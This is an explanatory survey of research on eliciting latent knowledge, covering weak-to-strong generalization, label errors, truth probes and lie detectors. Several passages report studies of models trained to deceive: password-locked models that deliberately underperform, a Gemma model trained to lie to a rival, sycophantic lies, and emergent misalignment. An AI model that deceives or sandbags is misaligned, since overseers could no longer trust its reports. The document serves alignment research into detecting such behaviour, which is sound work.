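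The translator may also need only a pointer, but its pointer could differ in length from the simulator's. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* suggests that a predictor's information about what people think may be easier to translate than its information about the world. Christiano and colleagues considered whether sharing parameters with a predictor that models people could help the translator, but they doubt it, because the simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well. If the two pointers are nearly the same length, mistakes in the labels can easily determine whether the model learns the translator or the simulator.

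### How many mistakes it takes

The two-part code gives a rough figure. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and get 2% of them wrong, always in ways that a good model of people would predict. The simulator then predicts every label and pays nothing for the data. The translator knows the right answers but not which labels are wrong, so it does best by giving each right answer a probability of 98%. It pays 0.029 bits for a correct label and 5.64 bits for a wrong one, which averages

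0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.141 bits per label

If the simulator takes 10,000 more bits to state than the translator, it has the lower total after about 71,000 labels (10,000 / 0.141). If the only difference is a slightly longer pointer, which adds 100 bits, the simulator has the lower total after about 710 labels.

| Labels that are wrong | Translator's cost per label | Crossover if the simulator takes 10,000 more bits | Crossover if it takes 100 more bits |
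|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 bits | 71,000 labels (1,400 mistakes) | 710 labels (14 mistakes) |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 bits | 880,000 labels (880 mistakes) | 8,800 labels (9 mistakes) |
| 0.01% | 0.00147 bits | 6.8 million labels (680 mistakes) | 68,000 labels (7 mistakes) |

More careful labelling lets engineers collect many more labels before training favours the simulator over the translator. But the total number of mistakes those labels can contain falls, because each mistake counts more heavily against a translator that assigns mistakes a lower probability.

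All this assumes that the mistakes are predictable. If people press the wrong key now and then, the simulator can't predict the slips either, so it needs the same 0.141 bits per label and there is no crossover. If the simulator predicts half of the mistakes and the other half are random, the first crossover in the table moves from 71,000 labels to about 165,000.

A reporter can also fit predictable mistakes without simulating a whole person. Suppose every mistake comes from a single misconception that takes 200 bits to state. A translator with this misconception added as an exception fits the labels as well as the simulator does, and beats the plain translator after about 1,400 labels. It would repeat that one error but would still report a theft that the camera missed. But a hundred unrelated misconceptions at 200 bits each would take 20,000 bits, which is twice the simulator's extra length.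 So the variety of people's mistakes may favour simulation more than their number does.

Ordinary training does not minimise description length, so these figures show which way the labels push a network but can't be used to predict when a real network would switch.

Christiano and colleagues consider data errors a more tractable problem than the learner's inductive bias. If a training method favours the translator when the labels are perfect, it will also tolerate some small rate of error, which they call the margin of error. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest several ways to stay within the margin:

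- Penalise an answer only when a person finds an alternative unambiguously better, so that a reporter gains nothing by copying arbitrary details of how people answer.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong, and let people decline to answer when they are unsure.
- Find the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, then label them again or discard them.
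- Make the reporter learn from fewer examples, though not by sharing parameters with the predictor, which might itself favour simulation.

The third suggestion works best when mistakes are rare and stand out. A misconception that most labellers share would produce hundreds of wrong labels that agree with one another, so none would look like an outlier. The critic seems more promising for shared misconceptions, because a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgments should find where the two differ. But it would help only if people believed it when it contradicted something they were sure of.

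### Strong students with weak supervisors

The first large experiments on this question used a small language model in place of the human labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. They scored the result by the performance gap recovered:

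(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60% and recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Almost every student outperformed its supervisor. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer,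 students usually recovered only about 10%.

The students did copy some errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is impossible without shared mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of the questions. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The students seem to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later, as one would expect if the mistakes were harder to learn.

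Larger student models agreed with their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to store those errors and the training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests a loss term that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method relies on the student's own inclination being better than the label. If pretraining has inclined a model towards the popular answer,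 rewarding its confidence could reinforce the misconception.

Another result suggests that the students had information about the right answers that they didn't use. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original large model was 72% accurate. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the network's activity, even though the network's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks recognised birds well but gave too much weight to the background.

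### Are human mistakes easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues raise a serious problem with their experiment. Their student models had learned from human writing, where modelling the quirks of a small language model was of little use. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so copying a human supervisor may be much easier for them. The encouraging results might therefore depend on the supervisor's errors being unfamiliar to the student.

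One set of experiments varied the kind of error in the labels while keeping the number of errors the same. In the first, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The student learned from the supervisor's labels but used all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Students did little better than their supervisors. When the experimenters instead produced the same number of errors by flipping correct labels at random, the students became much more accurate than their labels. Another experiment gave wrong labels to the longest questions, an error that is easy to learn, and the students began to copy it much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's mistakes.

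In the most extreme version, every question included a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student needed to read only one word to copy the supervisor. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term they recovered 4.6%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks, and the term's effect varied a lot between tasks.

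The crossover calculation predicts this when the pointer is very short and explains every label. A human misconception is probably harder to find in a network than a word in the prompt, but easier to find than the mistakes of an unfamiliar small model. The original results therefore likely understate how much models copy human labellers' mistakes, and the extreme test likely overstates it.

Theoretical work since then supports the idea that what matters is whether a student can represent the errors. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), earlier theory shows that students improve on their supervisors when they can't fit the supervisors' mistakes, and that the improvement tracks how poorly they fit the labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact result for a student that fits a linear model to a fixed set of features with unlimited weak labels. Measured as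 average squared error:

supervisor's error = errors the student can represent + errors it can't represent

student's error = errors the student can represent + what it would get wrong with perfect labels

The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. It is more accurate than its supervisor only if the errors it filters out are larger than those it would make with perfect labels. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The accuracy of the labels therefore doesn't determine whether a student will improve on them. Language models are not linear, but if a similar rule holds for them, pretraining on human text makes people's misconceptions harder to filter out, because it teaches the network to represent them.

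Other explanations for students' success don't remove this concern. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than its teacher, it has stronger or different regularization, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper looks for a further mechanism in a case without these advantages, where teacher and student fit the same kind of linear model and the student trains to convergence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training too long on weak labels. But stopping early helps only if the student learns the task before the errors, and it learned the errors early in the case of the mislabelled long questions.

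Adding labellers doesn't solve the problem if they share an error. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors contain no information about the error they have in common. They also construct two cases with the same unlabelled data and the same supervisors, but a different best way to weight the supervisors. Correct labels can determine which weighting is best. The number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has, so a few well-chosen labels may be enough. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that existing studies generally assume clean data for the task, whereas in practice both the weak teacher and the unlabelled examples often have systematic biases.

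### Doing without the labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that avoids copying a labeller by using no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper tested the method on a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators got 53.8% right on 48 examples labelled for use in prompts and 60% right on 100 test examples. The method reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. Prompting the model with the human labels did worse.

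This is rare evidence from real human labels, and it shows that they can limit a model's performance. It is weaker evidence on whether models copy misconceptions, because the labels were right only 53.8% of the time. A student model could do badly simply because labels that close to random carry little information about the task.

A method without labels must also find the right concept by itself. The method failed when the researchers arbitrarily defined the better poems as those containing the word "sun", because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem would suggest that rule. Truth may be a much more natural concept for a language model than that rule, but the method could still find another natural concept instead.

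Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods, and methods trained only on easy questions, on pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They then tested the methods on political statements that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy.

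So training without labels avoids their errors, but the result still depends on what is most salient in the model, and an authority's stated answer is highly salient. The professor's answer was in the prompt, which makes this test resemble the most extreme one by Burns and colleagues. The main experiments on this point used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. The study also left out methods based on the confidence term, so it doesn't show whether that term would have helped.

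### Reading the truth from a model trained to err

A model that copies its labeller may still represent the truth. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. One of them, a version of DeepSeek 7B, learned to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model when the password was missing. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations recovered most of its coding ability, and so did reinforcement learning.

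Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes could recover the truth from a model that errs systematically. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, but followed a plausible but mistaken rule when Bob appeared. Under Bob's rules, for example, a city was in the northern hemisphere if it was east of Greenwich, and a sum was correct if its first digit was one too high.

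The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice, then tested on prompts with Bob. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could fit the training data by detecting either one. On Bob's prompts the two differed, so a probe that detected the correct answer would disagree with the model's output.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions also distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, so it could flag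 unusual processing without any examples of false answers.

A model has to work out the correct answer to follow some of Bob's rules. For example, it can't tell whether a sum's first digit is one too high without computing the correct sum, so probes unsurprisingly could find the right answer there. The hemisphere rule doesn't require the correct answer, since longitude doesn't directly indicate latitude, yet the best method recovered 92% of the gap on that rule's hardest questions. The networks apparently computed the right answer even when they didn't need it for the output.

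But training also rewarded the quirky models for continuing to compute the truth, because half of each model's task was to answer correctly for Alice. The password-locked models were rewarded in a similar way. A model that learns from one set of flawed human labels has no such task, and if the labellers' misconception covers a whole subject, nothing in the fine-tuning rewards the model for continuing to compute the truth about it. The probe results of Burns and colleagues are better evidence for this case, because their student models saw only the supervisor's labels during fine-tuning and the correct answers still became easier for a probe to read.

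Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examines the ambiguity in the Alice training more closely. In his game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true answer is also the prescribed one, so a probe trained only on those cases can't distinguish the two, a problem he calls perfect aliasing. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned through reinforcement learning to deceive the rival every time. At its final layer, a probe trained on ally cases scored 0.006 on rival cases, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activity.

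The second probe shows that the secret bit was still there, and that the first probe had ended up tracking something like the prescribed answer. A researcher with only the first probe might conclude that the model had erased the truth. In earlier layers, the probe trained on ally cases could also reach 1.000, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle layers are safer than late ones. Jayabahu notes that the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including correctly labelled rival cases, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt, which is much easier than finding something the model had to infer.

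The same aliasing affects probes for truth whenever their training examples are claims that people generally get right. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with situations in which a user expects a false statement. In tests mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these situations and on sycophantic lies. A probe can therefore work across many subjects and still depend partly on what a listener expects to hear.

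As of late 2026, these experiments support two fairly firm conclusions. Models copy errors more readily when the errors are easy for them to represent, and the right answer can often be recovered from the internal activations of a model that gives the wrong one. None of the experiments fine-tunes a strong model on a large set of human labels that share a natural misconception and then tests whether the truth can be recovered from its activations. Such an experiment would need correct labels held out from training, on a subject where most people are wrong. It would also need to vary how often the misconception appeared in pretraining, because a model pretrained on thousands of examples of the mistake may need very few wrong labels to start repeating it.

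## What models learn from text that contradicts itself

A language model trains on a great deal of text that contradicts itself before anyone fine-tunes it on labels. Some web pages repeat the myth about the Great Wall, for example, and others correct it. If pretraining produces a variable for truth, it must be because the variable helps predict what people write.

One explanation is that identifying the writer helps a model predict whether the next claim will be accurate. Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed this in *Personas as a way to model truthfulness in language models* (2024). As Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues summarise the proposal in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a model learns to recognise personas, types of writer who are mostly truthful or mostly not. Style helps to tell them apart, since an encyclopaedia is formal and a social media post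 is casual. But a model that goes by style alone would treat a myth in formal prose as reliable. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting information favoured the more formal version.

### One bit per document

Ravfogel and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a document that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model could therefore infer a "truth bit", a latent variable with two values, from the first claim and use it to predict later claims.

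They calculate how much this helps in an artificial dataset. Each training sequence states two facts, each made up of a subject followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France" followed by "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from a long list.

Take a model that has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict the second one. If it has inferred the truth bit, it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true sequences and spreads its probability evenly over the list in false ones. If it ignores the bit, it has to hedge, giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and sharing 1 − ρ among the rest. Hedging costs log₂(1/ρ) extra bits when the sequence is true and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) when it is false. So for a very long list, the average gain from the truth bit is

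H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It peaks at one bit when ρ is 0.5, so a truth bit is most useful when half the training text is false. It falls to 0.72 bits at 0.8, 0.08 bits at 0.99 and zero at 1, where all the text is true and a truth bit is useless.

This variable is much simpler than the one in the earlier worked example, where a truth-and-report model had to encode the truth of every claim. Here the model infers one bit for the whole document, and that bit helps with every later claim. However, the model must already have stored the usual answers.

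There is little evidence that real text clusters in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true, certainly false or less certain. Of the 71,274 events with a certain label, 2.09% were false. Pairs of events from the same article were both false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. If one event is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to 4.3%. By the same arithmetic as above, knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits, though an article with many events provides more information.

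The labels follow a scheme for recording how a text presents events, so a "certain-false" event is probably one that the article says did not happen, such as talks that two governments cancelled. An article can be entirely accurate about that. If so, the figures show that denials cluster in news articles, but not whether mistakes do. Mistakes plausibly cluster on conspiracy websites or in books about the four humours, but nobody has measured how much a language model gains from that clustering.

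### How one layer can compute the bit

A transformer with a single attention layer is enough to compute the truth bit. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one with fixed, uniform attention and worked out how it does so:

1. The attention layer adds together contributions from the subject and from the attribute that follows it.
2. The subject contributes the attribute the network has memorised for it, minus a copy of itself. "France" contributes "Paris" minus "France".
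3. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to, minus a copy of itself. "Paris" contributes "France" minus "Paris", so after a true statement everything cancels.
4. If the text says that the capital of France is Rome, the second contribution is "Italy" minus "Rome", and nothing cancels.
5. Layer normalisation then rescales the network's internal state to a fixed length. After a true statement the state was short, so rescaling enlarges what remains of it, including the prediction for the second fact. After a false statement the state was long, and the same prediction comes out weaker.

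If all four terms have length one and are at right angles to one another, their sum has a squared length of 4 for Rome and 0 for Paris. Other parts of the state keep the whole state from being zero. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the position of the first attribute, no linear probe can separate true from false statements before normalisation, but one can afterwards. A researcher who probed this network would find a clear truth direction, meaning a direction in its activity that separates true from false statements, even though the network only compares an attribute with the one it predicted.

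### Facts first, truth later

In a version where every part of the network was trainable, with ρ at 0.99, training had two phases. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it still gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first one had been wrong. The truth bit appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches, after roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the network stopped predicting correct attributes in false sequences.

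The bit also emerged at ρ = 0.999, where it saves only about 0.01 bits per sequence, but it emerged later. So training can find a variable that lowers the loss very little, if the network has already learned the parts and sees enough examples. This gives some reason to think training could find a truth variable, whose advantage over consensus was also small in the earlier examples. At ρ = 1, where the gain is zero, the bit never appeared in the fully trained networks.

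Real language models show a looser version of this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, saved at different points in its training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe separated true preceding statements from false ones. The probe's score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

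| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the two phases overlap, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, so large models may compute something similar in another way.

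They also tested whether false context affects a model's answers. In Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they pushed the model's internal state from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct answer tended to become more likely again, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore influenced the output, at least for facts about which languages people speak, the only type they used.

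None of this separates truth from consensus. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. Errors are spread over hundreds of alternatives, so no single error is nearly as common, even at ρ = 0.5. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the truth that probes find in language models as consistency with the majority of training examples. If 90% of the documents about the Great Wall said that it was visible from the Moon, the same circuit would memorise "visible", and Alan Bean's report would produce the long, uncancelled state that a falsehood produces.

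A model could still learn something about myths from which claims appear together. Someone who corrects one popular myth probably corrects others too, so a variable for "corrects popular myths" could help the model predict the text of a document. But that variable only describes a kind of writer. To connect it with truth, the model would also need to learn that such writers agree with measurements and other reports that depend on the facts.

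### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

Krestnikov tested what happens when correct answers are no more common than incorrect ones. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, each incorrect solution contained a random but plausible error. In the other, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

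The usual test for such a model compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased. Suppose a model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and errors can take ten forms. It gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%, so it wins every comparison without preferring correct solutions at all. His alternative adds up all the errors that the generator could have produced:

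share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, summed share | One false rule, summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
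| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, and the figure for a second corpus was 59.4%. This preference for correct solutions is real but much weaker than the pairwise figure of 87.4% implies. The smaller models' very low shares are partly an artefact, because small models lose probability to strings that never appeared in their training data. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% after training on correct solutions alone, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

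The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. The last column covers only problems whose solutions had equal lengths, because the false ones were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a single mapping replaced names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models preferred the original paragraph 45.9% to 48.7% of the time.

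When two systems are both consistent, frequency determines which one a model prefers. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because the false rule gives only one wrong answer per problem. Random errors did not have this effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the training data.

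Training therefore favors correct answers over scattered errors, even when the errors outnumber them, but it favors a consistent error once that error is in the majority. A consensus variable would behave the same way. Shared mistakes matter most for whether models learn what is true or what people say, and they are consistent errors.

### Errors that a model can predict

An error can escape this filtering without following one simple rule. In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov created false answers by adding an offset to the correct product. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets to add, so a model could learn to predict the error.

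The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with one false rule. When the choice of offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share rose to about 48% or 49%.

The correct answer's share was below 50%, but it was still more probable than the false answer, with about 65% in direct comparison at 474 million parameters. The correct answer received roughly 43% of the total probability, the false answer that the rule selected received a quarter, and other possible errors received a third. Less confidence in the arithmetic could produce the same figures, and Krestnikov can't rule this out because the corpora with random and learnable errors contained different problems. The experiment does show that the correct answer loses its advantage when the errors become predictable.

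### The claim about description length

The first version of Krestnikov's paper made the stronger claim that models' preference for correct answers grows as the false system takes longer to describe. This would have directly supported the argument from description length, but his later measurements contradicted the claim.

One experiment gave each type of problem several false rules and chose among them at random. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 47% of pairwise comparisons when there was one false rule, and in 79% when there were two. The increase arose because the false answers divided their probability between two forms, which made each easier to beat. When the false answers were added together, the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The increase therefore doesn't support the earlier interpretation that the extra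 information needed to choose a rule counted against the false system.

The other experiment lengthened a single false rule by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets. These are the results for models with 86 million parameters:

| Offsets in the false rule | Share against the one error in the corpus | Share against all errors the rule could give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
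| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The first column of results rises as predicted, but only because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the offsets, which makes any one error look weak. When Krestnikov counted all the errors, the rise disappeared, and he withdrew the claim. The result for one offset remains unexplained, because the errors there follow a single consistent rule and the correct answer should have had no advantage, but it held 55.6%.

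In the two-part code, the number of bits needed to encode the answers clearly matters, since models favor correct answers over unpredictable errors but not over predictable ones. The number of bits needed to state the rule had no measurable effect. This is what one would expect from a training loss that includes only the bits needed to encode the answers.

The result weakens any argument that networks will learn the truth only because it can be stated more briefly. In the earlier example, deriving 1,000 claims from 50 facts saved 664 bits, but that saving alone may not affect what a network learns. Learning the facts could still help the network predict claims it hasn't seen, which lowers the loss directly. The experiment isn't a clean test of long rules against short ones, because the models learned the longer tables poorly and so never really had the long rule available. Marty and colleagues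 also measured how much training a network needs to learn a feature, which is different from the number of constants in a table.

The tie between correct answers and a single false rule isn't evidence against the simplicity argument. These corpora resemble the worked example without instrument readings, where a truth variable predicted nothing that a consensus variable couldn't. One of Krestnikov's side experiments comes closer to adding readings. He included steps that checked an answer using another kind of problem, which a false rule should fail. The correct answer then won 70.9% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, up from 47.2% and 51.4%. Both changes are in the direction the simplicity argument implies. But he measured them only with pairwise comparisons, which his other experiments had shown to be unreliable, and he draws no conclusion from them. All of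 his models are also far smaller than current commercial ones.

### What truth probes respond to

For larger models trained on ordinary text, most of the evidence comes from probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the truth direction a probe finds depends on the model's learned weights, not just on how the probe is fitted. On statements about classes of animals, the probes scored a perfect 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when random weights replaced the learned ones.

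Bao and colleagues also tested an objection by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had found that probes failed on negated sentences and blamed the probing method. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B and succeeded on every topic with the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

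A probe can also be right for the wrong reason, depending on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes classified almost all new sentences of the same form correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country are usually associated would produce this pattern, because the word "not" would not affect its output. Probes in the middle layers classified both forms correctly.

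Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts a model can recall, and fail when the model has to compute and hold intermediate results. This makes it harder to use them to test whether a model has learned truth or consensus, because the model would often have to correct people's shared mistakes by inference, such as by working out what an astronaut could see from the resolution of the human eye.

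The most systematic test of what probes respond to comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested eight earlier probes, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, using datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- For likelihood, the prompt contained examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, so that the model became more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
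- For a persona's belief, the prompt described a character who privately believed something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- For compliance, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it.

In another test, the model played characters such as a flat-earther, and each probe had to separate true replies from false ones given under the same character prompt. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for four earlier probes and one new one.

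| What the probe trained on | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Same character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

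In a network trained to predict text, likelihood is the most obvious thing a probe could detect instead of truth. Probes trained on simple facts mostly distinguished the two, but they did badly at distinguishing truth from compliance with instructions. The new probe in the last row did well on every test because its training data included true answers that disobeyed instructions. Its perfect scores on the first three tests are therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the character test is better evidence that it tracks something more general.

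The probes could still be detecting consensus. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect lies about things the model knew, so they kept only questions it answered correctly when it wasn't playing a character. On these questions, the true answer is also the model's usual answer, and for most of them it is also what most people say. They expect other confounding factors remain as well. With a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.171 on the last.

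A user's reply can also change a truth probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a question, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied. The probe's reading followed whichever answer the model ended up keeping. The probe may therefore have been measuring the model's commitment to an answer, which a user can change by disagreeing, without offering new evidence.

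*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a related weakness in probes. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, but probes trained on other kinds scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. Training on every kind together restored good performance, so there is a direction that covers them all. Chat training seems to make that direction harder to find. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the original version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

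The same study raises the question of whether models use a general truth direction. Pushing a model's state along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues did improve answers by pushing along a truth direction, but they had computed it from a single type of fact. If a probe can read a general truth variable that the model doesn't use, that would be a case of disuse.

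Reading truth from probes has two further problems. Most probes can only classify statements as true or false, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that they often do so confidently for statements that are neither. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements reworded to look less familiar without changing their meaning, and argues that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to training text. This would favor popular claims, which appear in that text in many wordings.

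### Popular misconceptions

A probe that follows truth and a probe that follows consensus give different results only on claims that most people get wrong. Current evidence on those claims is indirect. Sturgeon and colleagues tested false beliefs that were once common, such as the luminiferous aether. After role-play training, these beliefs averaged 0.43 on the truth probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims that people of the time also accepted. Training had raised the false beliefs' average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for false statements.

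These errors scored part of the way towards "true", possibly because of their subject matter or wording rather than their popularity. False claims on the same topics that the characters would have rejected had similar scores. Most modern text also says that the aether doesn't exist, so a probe for today's consensus and a probe for truth would both give a low score to the claim that it does.

Training can change which claims a probe classifies as true. Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, this fine-tuning raised false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale, although the training data was about medicine. The truth direction also rotated, so a probe from before the fine-tuning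 was no longer aligned with it. The meaning of a variable labelled "true" can evidently change without anyone training it to, which is the risk in collapse by relabelling.

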